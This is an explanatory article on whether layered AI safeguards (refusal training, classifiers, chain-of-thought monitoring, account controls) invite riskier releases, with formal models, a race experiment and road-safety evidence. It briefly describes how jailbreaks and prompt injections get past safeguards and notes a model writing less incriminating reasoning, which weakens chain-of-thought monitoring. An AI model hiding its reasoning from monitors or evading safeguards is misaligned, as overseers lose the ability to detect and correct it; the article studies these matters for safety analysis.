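# Risk Compensation and False Confidence from Layered AI Safeguards

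## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models protect them with several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block harmful questions and answers, look for misuse afterwards and close the accounts of people responsible. Engineers call this defense in depth, meaning that harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Risk compensation is a change towards riskier behavior in response to added protection. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. Critics of current AI safety practice argue that layered safeguards have a similar effect, encouraging companies to release more dangerous systems and users to give those systems more work. They add that the people behind each safeguard then check it less carefully, that nobody is clearly accountable for the result, and that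 everyone overestimates the total protection.

The idea came to AI from economics, where Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which human ratings steer the model's behavior. Because this method makes AI more reliable, it may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. Trammell took no firm position on whether the effect is large for AI.

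### The safeguards around a deployed model

A safeguard layer is one protective measure among several. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining certain requests, then attack it with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) and train it to resist those too. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

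Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that inspect requests, outputs or actions and block those that look harmful. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a particular kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request then has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that many jailbreaks reach only harmless material that the classifiers would otherwise block.

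Monitoring is slower and covers more activity. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account, which can expose an influence operation even when each message looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorized.

Account controls limit what each user can get from the model. They include identity checks, warnings and termination, and OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. People also serve as a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitors on the company's internal use of Astra alert staff who can stop a job. Outside the company, a ChatGPT user may have to review an action before a paused task continues.

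### Why developers stack them

Each of these layers can fail. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how. Users can sometimes extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Some attacks defeat content filters. Human reviewers are often too slow, and they show automation bias, a tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found that attackers who had ten attempts at a prompt injection, an input designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025.

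The usual answer to imperfect safeguards is to combine them in layers. Bengio and colleagues compare the approach to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none works perfectly. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Anthropic makes the same case for Fable 5, arguing that no single mechanism is a perfect defense but that the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse.

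The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks, which is close to the 8.5% that got past Astra's refusals in OpenAI's test. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other attack to beat the next. That is doubtful, partly because Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, so a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier. A change to one layer can also weaken another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating information there. Both changes make it harder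 to detect misbehavior by monitoring the chain of thought.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly raises their combined miss rate. If each of the three layers still misses 10% of attacks, but 2% of all attacks are of a kind that beats all three, the layers together miss about 2.05% of attacks. That is roughly twenty times the 0.1% they would miss if their failures were independent. Shared failures like these are one part of the political scientist Scott Sagan's critique of redundancy in nuclear security.

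The calculation also assumes that the same 1,000 attacks are made against the same model, with the same powers, whether there is one layer or three. The risk-compensation argument is directed at this second condition. If the developer responds to the extra layers by releasing a stronger model to more people, the condition fails even when the layers are perfectly independent.

### Expected harm and the offset

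A simple identity keeps track of what changes:

expected harm = exposure × chance that the safeguards fail × severity

Exposure is how much dangerous activity the safeguards must handle, given the system's capability, reach and autonomy. Severity is the average damage when the safeguards fail. If a new safeguard halves the chance of failure but exposure then doubles, the two changes cancel (½ × 2 = 1) and expected harm stays the same.

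A safeguard's offset is the share of its expected benefit that people lose by changing their behavior. The same safeguard would halve expected harm if nothing else changed. If exposure grows by 25%, the offset is 25%. If exposure doubles, the offset is 100%. If it triples, the offset is 200%, and expected harm is 50% higher than before the safeguard was installed. Trammell makes the general point that riskier use can cancel some, all, or more than all of a safety improvement, so one can't tell from the safeguard alone whether expected harm will fall or rise.

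The benefit of a stronger safeguard is harder to cancel completely. If a layer cuts failures tenfold, exposure must rise tenfold to wipe out the benefit. A rise that large is more plausible in AI than on the roads, because a company can move a model from a few trusted testers to the general public in a day, while nobody drives ten times as far because of an airbag. Severity can also rise if the new model can do more damage when something gets through. The failure rate may go up too, because a more capable model attracts more skilled attackers or because old monitors work less well on it.

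The identity includes only harm. An offset above 100% would show that total risk had risen, but it would not settle whether the release was a mistake, because a wider release also brings benefits.

### Terms for changed behavior and misplaced trust

Several neighboring ideas turn up in this debate, often under each other's names.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Riskier behavior in response to added protection | A cyclist who has put on a helmet takes a hill faster |
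| Peltzman effect | Risk compensation in response to safety regulation | A law requires seat belts, and belted drivers speed up |
| Risk homeostasis | Gerald Wilde's theory that people adjust their behavior to return to a fixed target level of risk | After engineers straighten a road, a driver speeds up until the trip feels exactly as risky as before |
| Moral hazard | Greater risk-taking by someone who does not bear the full cost if things go wrong | A tourist with full insurance parks a rental car carelessly |
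| Moral licensing | Greater readiness to act badly after having done something good | An employee gives to charity at lunch and pads an expense claim in the afternoon |
| Social shirking | Reduced effort by each checker because others are also checking | Two colleagues proofread a letter, and each skims it because the other will catch the errors |
| Safety theater | Measures that make people feel safer without making them correspondingly safer | A guard glances at any card that visitors hold up and waves everyone through |

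Risk compensation is the claim that people take more risks when a safeguard is in place. How much of the safeguard's benefit this offsets has to be measured. Risk homeostasis is the much stronger claim that the offset tends towards 100% whatever the safeguard. Evidence of a small offset therefore supports risk compensation and counts against risk homeostasis.

Moral hazard, unlike risk compensation, can arise without any new protection. A tourist who insures a rental car may drive it less carefully because someone else will pay for the damage, even though the car is no sturdier. A cyclist who takes more risks because of a helmet is responding to real protection and still suffers the injuries from a crash. The two effects can occur together in AI, where a company decides on a release and other people may suffer most of the damage, but they call for different remedies. Making the company liable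 would address moral hazard, but would not stop it from compensating for safeguards that really do lower its own risk.

In moral licensing, a person's sense of having behaved well triggers the riskier behavior, even if neither the danger nor the losses they would bear have changed. In social shirking, each check is worse than it would have been alone, so the failure rate can rise while exposure stays constant. Safety theater describes the safety measure itself, regardless of how people respond to it.

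False confidence is the belief that a set of safeguards works better than it does. It is an error, whereas risk compensation can be rational. A climber who attempts a harder route with a stronger rope may have judged the rope correctly and chosen to trade the extra safety for a better climb. A climber who attempts the same route on a frayed rope that he thinks is sound has false confidence.

Risk compensation can increase harm when a developer overestimates its safeguards. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attacks with one layer that misses 10% of them, so 100 succeed. It adds two more layers, believes that the three together miss 0.1%, and expands its release until it faces 20,000 attacks. If the belief is right, 20 attacks succeed, so harm falls by four fifths even though exposure has grown twentyfold. But if the layers share the weakness described above and miss 2.05%, about 410 attacks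 succeed, and harm roughly quadruples while the developer believes it has fallen.

If the developer had held the same false belief but kept its release at the old size, only about 20 attacks would have succeeded. The harm came from expanding the release, so it depends on how far people act on the belief. If the developer had only doubled exposure, the flawed layers would have let through 41 attacks, still well below the original 100. A commenter on Trammell's essay therefore went too far in suggesting that a project has a negative effect whenever people think it reduced risk by far more than it did.

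### Four claims that need separate evidence

The critics' argument is really a bundle of claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

The most familiar claim is that safeguards lead developers to release more and users to delegate more. Developers come close to saying the first half of this. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release, but gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it said its objective was to get the model's frontier capabilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible, and that this required managing the risks. OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the work to strengthen Astra's safeguards, and likewise cited their strength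 as its reason for thinking it could release the model.

Such statements establish that safeguards enable releases, but not that the releases raise total risk. Total risk rises only if exposure and severity grow by more than failures shrink. Developers add protection because a model is dangerous, so the most heavily protected models would also be the most dangerous even if nobody compensated. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, for example, Anthropic stated that more capable models warrant stronger safeguards, and it added real-time classifiers and wider monitoring to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. The useful comparison is between what a developer released and what it would have released without the safeguards, which might be a weaker model, nothing, or the same model with less protection.

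A different claim is that organizations scrutinize each layer less once other layers back it up. At least one practice counts against this. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety evaluations with the system-level safeguards switched off, to check that the model's own behavior met the company's standard. It also warned that its jailbreak results measured only one layer. Testing a layer alone is a good sign, but it does not show how hard staff work to fix a weakness when they know a classifier will probably catch the failures it causes.

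Critics also say that responsibility spreads until nobody holds it. Bengio and colleagues describe conditions that could lead to this, with risk management divided among data and cloud providers, model developers and the platforms that host models, and limited sharing of information between them. A provider, the company that supplies a model, may assume that the deployer, the company that builds it into a product, screens its own customers. The deployer may assume that the provider's classifiers make screening unnecessary. Establishing whether such gaps occur in practice requires evidence from contracts and incidents. The number of participants alone does not prove it, since hospitals and airlines also involve many parties.

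The final claim is that people overrate the safeguards as a whole. Testing it requires measuring both how well people think the safeguards work and how well they actually work. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across real uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose about them. With such limited evidence, people could be wrong in either direction, and a developer that underrates its safeguards would hold back a model it could have released safely. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so outsiders are poorly placed to catch either mistake in time.

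## Formal models of when added safety is cancelled out

Trammell's essay on risk compensation contains a small mathematical model in which a developer responds to better safety work by taking so much extra risk that the offset exceeds 100%, making a catastrophe more likely than before. This is surprising because the developer understands the danger and would itself suffer in a catastrophe, so one would expect it to keep at least part of the safety benefit.

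### One developer, one decision

In the model, people outside the company have already done some amount of safety work, S. The developer takes S as given and chooses C, which stands for capability: how powerful its AI system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system then either causes a catastrophe or proves safe. The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If C is zero, survival is certain. Raising C lowers the chance of survival, and raising S makes any given C less dangerous. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so if S doubles and the developer then doubles C, the risk is exactly what it was before.

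The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is the value of going without the system, compared with suffering the catastrophe. A developer with k = 0 thinks a world without its AI is as bad as the catastrophe. Most people would put k above zero. The developer maximizes its expected payoff:

P × (C + k)

Each small step up in C raises the payoff in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival in proportion to 1/S. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which happens when

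C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the first step isn't worth the risk, and C stays at zero.

When k = 1 and S = 1, the developer chooses C = 0 and survival is certain. With S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival drops to about 0.61. With S = 10, it chooses C = 9, and the chance drops to about 0.41, so catastrophe is more likely than not despite ten times as much safety work.

If the developer had kept C at 1 while S rose from 2 to 10, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to about 10%. Instead, the developer increases capability and the chance rises to 59%, an offset of roughly 167%. The developer makes no error by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises with every increase in safety work, from 1 when S = 1 to about 1.2 when S = 2 and about 4.1 when S = 10.

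Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy on carrots. When carrots get cheaper, shoppers who see carrots and potatoes as substitutes buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at any given chance of survival, so a given level of capability reduces the chance of survival by less. A developer who sees capability and survival as substitutes will then choose more capability and a lower chance of survival.

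How far the developer goes depends on k. If k = 0, it always sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. This is an offset of exactly 100%, as Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis would predict. If k is negative, meaning the developer would rather risk catastrophe than live without AI, extra safety work improves survival, though from a very low base. Extra safety work therefore backfires when developers have something to lose, because they start out careful.

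The model omits another way that added safety can be cancelled out. A developer may do less safety work of its own when others do more, which economists call crowding out. Suppose the developer wants S to be 10. If outsiders supply 4, it supplies 6, and if they supply 7, it supplies 3. S stays at 10 despite the outsiders' extra work. This differs from risk compensation because C never changes. Both effects take time. If outsiders improve safety after the developer has settled its plans, risk falls by the full amount until the developer next reconsiders them.

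### What happens when capability stops being useful

The backfire in the model continues forever because C has no upper limit. In practice, a developer usually reaches a level beyond which it would gain nothing from more capability or wider release, even if there were no danger. If that level is 4, the developer follows the same rule as before until C reaches 4, then stops raising it.

| Safety work (S) | C with no ceiling | Chance of survival | C with a ceiling of 4 | Chance of survival |
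|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.92 |

With the ceiling, more safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. The first improvements lead the developer to build something dangerous. Once it is building as much as it wants, each further improvement goes entirely to lowering the risk. Survival recovers slowly, returning to its S = 2 level of 0.61 only when S reaches 8.

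Aviation seems to have followed this path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Planes became safe enough to attract passengers. Later safety work made each flight much safer without leading pilots to fly recklessly, since doing so gains an airline almost nothing. Trammell suggests that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because a little more speed can win them a race.

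Trammell acknowledges that the sharp corner at the ceiling is artificial. A real developer would probably stay a little below its ceiling and move up gradually as safety improved. Compensation should still be strong when fear of an accident keeps a developer far below the level it would otherwise choose, and weak when the developer is already close to that level.

The main objection to applying the model to AI, raised by a commenter on the essay, is that developers are not meaningfully holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, and the benefit of safety work is not offset. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024, but expected it to change once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners suggests that some restraint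 now exists, at least for some models. The objection also implies that evidence of compensation should appear in the systems a company has been holding back.

### Misjudging the safety work

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows S. Suppose instead that it always believes S is twice its true value. With k = 1 and no ceiling, it then chooses C = 3 when S = 2, and the chance of survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. When S = 10, it chooses C = 19, and the chance of survival is 0.15 instead of 0.41. Overconfidence lowers the chance of survival at both levels of S, but in this example adding safety work is harmful whether or not the developer is overconfident.

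How much a developer compensates depends on how large it thinks the improvement is. Suppose it correctly believes that S = 2, and then a new safeguard raises S to 4. If the developer judges the new value correctly, it raises C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If it thinks S has risen to 8, it raises C to 7, and survival falls to 0.17. If it thinks S has risen only to 3, it raises C to 2, and survival stays at 0.61. If it doesn't notice the improvement, it leaves C at 1, and survival rises to 0.78.

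So false confidence can make compensation much worse. In this model, honest reporting can also reduce safety. The best safeguards are those that work better than the developer thinks, and a developer that learned how well they work would take more risk, cancelling some of the protection.

### Adding rivals

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) introduces an interactive model in which companies compete to build a risky technology, and each picks a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve, making systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies can then keep the same performance and gain the extra safety, or move along the new curve to a stronger and riskier system.

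Competition pushes companies to trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, describes a case where a breakthrough makes many AI systems much easier to align, every company learns how to use it, and a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever. As in the model with one developer, this stops once more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety, because they have already reached that limit. Companies that are somewhat careful can still become less careful, and a small safety improvement can tempt them to do so.

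The two models differ on how often safety work does net harm. Trammell expected more than full compensation to be typical whenever a developer has a positive k and is far below its ceiling. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. It requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers the complete cancellation of a safety gain a much more realistic worry.

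Lowering k is a crude way to add a rival to Trammell's formula, since going without a powerful system is worse if a competitor has one. At S = 2, lowering k from 1 to 0 makes the developer raise C from 1 to 2, and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.37. But at k = 0, extra safety work leaves the chance of survival unchanged instead of reducing it. Rivalry can therefore make the world more dangerous while making a new safeguard less likely to backfire. The claim that "competition makes things worse" does not distinguish these two effects.

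*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If that is right, a safeguard that lowered the shared risk could lead two cautious firms to start racing, a sudden form of compensation. The firms also find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities from each other.

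Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and examined the effect of giving one of them cheaper computing power. This often improves safety when the developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often be harmful when it is only somewhat more safety-conscious.

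Competition doesn't always work against safety, however. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's profits. The supplier might invest too little, because it didn't receive the full value of its safety work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome of a race, and that the race's effects on safety have to be established in each setting.

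### The dangerous valley

The calculations above don't prove that a developer who raises C has done anything wrong, because everyone would accept the gamble if they valued the system as the developer does. Raising C becomes a problem when the developer gets much of the benefit and other people bear much of the risk.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the result a "dangerous valley". Even a selfish developer won't deploy a very unsafe system, for fear of the consequences. A very safe system is worth deploying for everyone. At intermediate levels of safety, deployment is worthwhile for the developer, but the expected harm to society outweighs the expected benefit.

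Suppose a developer gains 10 from deployment and would lose 50 in a catastrophe, so it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Society as a whole gains 30 from deployment but would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, so it breaks even at 3%. The valley is the range between 3% and 20%. If safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, the developer now deploys, and society goes from zero to an expected loss of 70, so the work is harmful if it stops there. Further work that cuts the chance to 1% turns this loss into an expected gain of 20.

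The valley can occur without false confidence, since the developer in this example knows the odds exactly. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem, though they note that a developer could also end up in the valley by misjudging its system. They add that the valley can affect anyone with a say in deployment, including regulators, and that it can occur before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that might already be dangerous at that stage. They still expect that institutions could manage these problems well enough for their support of alignment work to be highly beneficial overall.

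The valley is wide when private and public stakes differ greatly and disappears when they are equal, so liability could narrow the valley.

### An experiment with a simulated AI race

The models assume that developers respond sensibly to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) measured how people responded when placed in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 of them, in 172 pairs, in the main analysis.

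Each participant played a company racing a single competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

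At the end of the race, a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% chance of a setback.

On average, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, and they found no difference. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict who would play Unsafe. The 10% group played Unsafe significantly more than the others, which is consistent with risk compensation, but the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The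 researchers had also added that group later, and its mix of nationalities was quite different.

Even taken at face value, the compensation is small. At the average rate of Unsafe play, a winner in the 60% group faced a setback risk of about 33.5%. At the same rate, the risk in the 10% group would have been about 5.6%, but that group's extra Unsafe choices raised it to 6.4%. Those choices cancelled about 3% of the risk reduction, in a game where playing Unsafe was tempting and players could see their risk on the screen.

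Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed a simplified version of the same game with four strategies and found that playing Unsafe throughout was an equilibrium at maximum risks of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the opponent, so two such players would never choose Unsafe. Perfectly calculating players would therefore have behaved completely differently in the 90% and 60% groups, but real players behaved almost the same in both.

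Participants did seem to notice each other's choices. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the competitor had just done so, after allowing for race position and other factors. This finding is exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading it as the causal effect of one round on the next. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but the result was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind was associated with less Unsafe play.

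People playing for a couple of pounds are a poor proxy for an AI company with lawyers, engineers and months to deliberate. A company might calculate much more carefully, and so compensate more. The experiment also involved no harm to anyone but the players. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a change in risk automatically produces the large, smooth response in the equations.

### The doomed climber

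Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may make an eventual disaster worse, a more drastic conclusion than that of any of these models. Their argument is philosophical and uses the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking some bones.

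The argument has four premises. First, AI will have a serious failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails this way, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures should make us expect AI to be more powerful at that point. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

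The argument doesn't cover every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments and using airplane maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously lead to more dangerous instruments or planes. They then consider three ways to resist the argument when it is applied to AI.

Optimists argue that a serious failure isn't inevitable, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while almost any random use of great power does damage. They don't think using AI to improve safety would settle the matter, because its abilities to protect and to harm would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough to cause a serious failure.

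Mitigation aims to reduce the harm from a failure that is expected to happen, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that nets can keep up as the potential fall gets higher, and argue that nets may also delay the fall. But they concede an important exception, which is handles fixed to the rock. These would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she might climb higher and still expect less injury. Some of the layers around today's models resemble handles more than chalk, which only improves grip. For example, a monitor that lets staff stop a job midway limits the damage of a failure that has already begun.

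Holists object to judging the whole future by its first accident. People might learn from a larger accident, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a terrible one. In one version of the objection, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously save it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI is like this case, because later disasters aren't certain and an early one might lead people to prevent them.

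### Which premise carries the weight

The most obvious weak point seems to be the claim that failure is certain, but the argument only needs failure to remain fairly likely whatever anyone does. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year and a failure does damage equal to the square of the AI's power at the time. The first failure comes in year 2 without safeguards and does damage of 4, while with them it would come in year 5 and do damage of 25. If the safeguards also leave a good chance that no failure ever happens, the expected damage is 25 times the probability of failure, so they are worth having only if that probability is below 16%.

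Nobody in this example changed their behavior. AI became more powerful on schedule, and the safeguards only delayed the first failure until it could do more harm. The climber argument can therefore hold without risk compensation, unlike Trammell's, although safety work ends up doing harm in both. This also weakens one reply on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter under *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* pointed out that developers are rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. That counts against the idea that safety work enables AI to become more powerful, but delaying a failure could still make it more harmful.

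The argument depends more than it seems to on the second premise, which ties the state of the world to the *first* failure. A climber who falls stops climbing, but an AI industry might carry on after a failure. If failures without safeguards came every year from year 2 to year 5, the damage would be 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 54, compared with 25 for the single failure with safeguards. The early failure is better only if it prevents the later ones, by frightening people into slowing down or by teaching them how to be safe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to holists that the reasoning applies to each climb separately. But each new climb starts from the ground, while developers who have an accident keep most of what they have built.

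The outcome then depends on whether early accidents lead to restraint. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein argued that preventing accidents may lower the chance of a ban on dangerous AI research, because people won't support a ban until they have seen harm. They proposed using accidents, when they occur, to build support for a ban.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred found this intuitively appealing but doubted that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a distant and uncertain goal. People might also draw the wrong lesson from an accident, since companies that profit from AI could present it as a technical fault they can fix. And the warning might never come if a dangerous system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they support neither causing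 nor allowing accidents, and want only to put more effort into getting policy changed after one happens. On that reading, their proposal is compatible with installing every available safeguard and no longer supports withholding any.

Other critics dispute the likelihood of disaster itself. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argued that *AI Survival Stories* fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons for lowering the probability that it will succeed. That position is more modest than the first premise of the climber argument, although the two concern different disasters. Another objection, from the LessWrong discussion, is that the climber argument overlooks the measure some safety advocates most want,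 which is to stop AI development. In the analogy, this would mean telling the climber to come down, which doesn't increase the height from which she could fall.

### Possibility without size

These models show that added safety can raise total risk even when nobody is confused. This is a concern when the developer is holding back, the safeguard makes stronger systems usable, and others bear much of the harm. The models can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because it depends on modelling choices that nobody has checked against data.

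The shape of the survival curve is one such choice. In a reply to a commenter, Trammell replaced the exponential curve with P = 1 − C²/S, on which the first small steps in capability carry almost no risk. With k = 1 and S = 5, the developer chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 0.80, compared with 0.45 on the original curve. Extra safety work still lowers the chance of survival, but never below two thirds, whereas on the original curve it falls towards 0.37.

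A more basic difficulty is that S has no unit, so nobody can say whether a new classifier moves a developer from S = 2 to S = 3 or from S = 50 to S = 51. On the original curve with a ceiling of 4, the first change lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 51%, and the second raises it from 92.3% to 92.5%.

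## Population studies of roads, sport and health

The models do not determine the size of the offset, which road-safety researchers have spent fifty years trying to measure. They have an advantage over anyone studying AI because cars crash often enough for researchers to compare deaths with and without a given safeguard. Most studies since Peltzman's suggest a smaller response than he found, although anti-lock brakes are a persistent exception.

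### Peltzman and his critics

In the 1960s, US regulators began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman's 1975 study tested whether these rules had saved lives, using American accident data from 1947 to 1972. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes the method. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used the model to predict what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared the prediction with the actual rate.

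The two were about the same. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents causing only property damage had increased. More aggressive driving by better-protected drivers would explain the whole pattern. Useless equipment would not, because it would have left pedestrians no worse off.

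In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, and they only then looked for a change in behavior to explain this.

This method is fragile because nobody observed the drivers. Researchers infer compensation by comparing forecast deaths with actual deaths, so an error in the forecast looks the same as a change in driving. Suppose 100 people would have died without the rules and 90 died with them. If the model wrongly predicts 90 deaths without the rules, the researcher sees no benefit and concludes that riskier driving cancelled it.

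Crandall and Graham reexamined the question in 1984 with data up to 1981. They added variables that Peltzman had left out, such as the average weight of cars and the share of miles driven on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they too found signs that regulation had increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but the increase was much too small to offset the lives saved inside cars.

Leon Robertson had criticized the original study earlier in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), which pointed to other research in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. A later analysis, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, so it did not need a long forecast. After adjustment for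 vehicle type and age, the standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also associated with somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman reported.

Official totals of lives saved can't settle this dispute. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for the US road-safety agency NHTSA that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He started with the deaths that occurred and calculated how many more there would have been if the same vehicles had lacked the equipment. The estimate therefore largely leaves out any crashes that happened because drivers felt safer.

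### Wilde's fixed target

The psychologist Wilde went further than Peltzman, who had not claimed that the offset must be complete. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people always return to a target level of risk. If so, a safety measure has no lasting effect unless it changes that target, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

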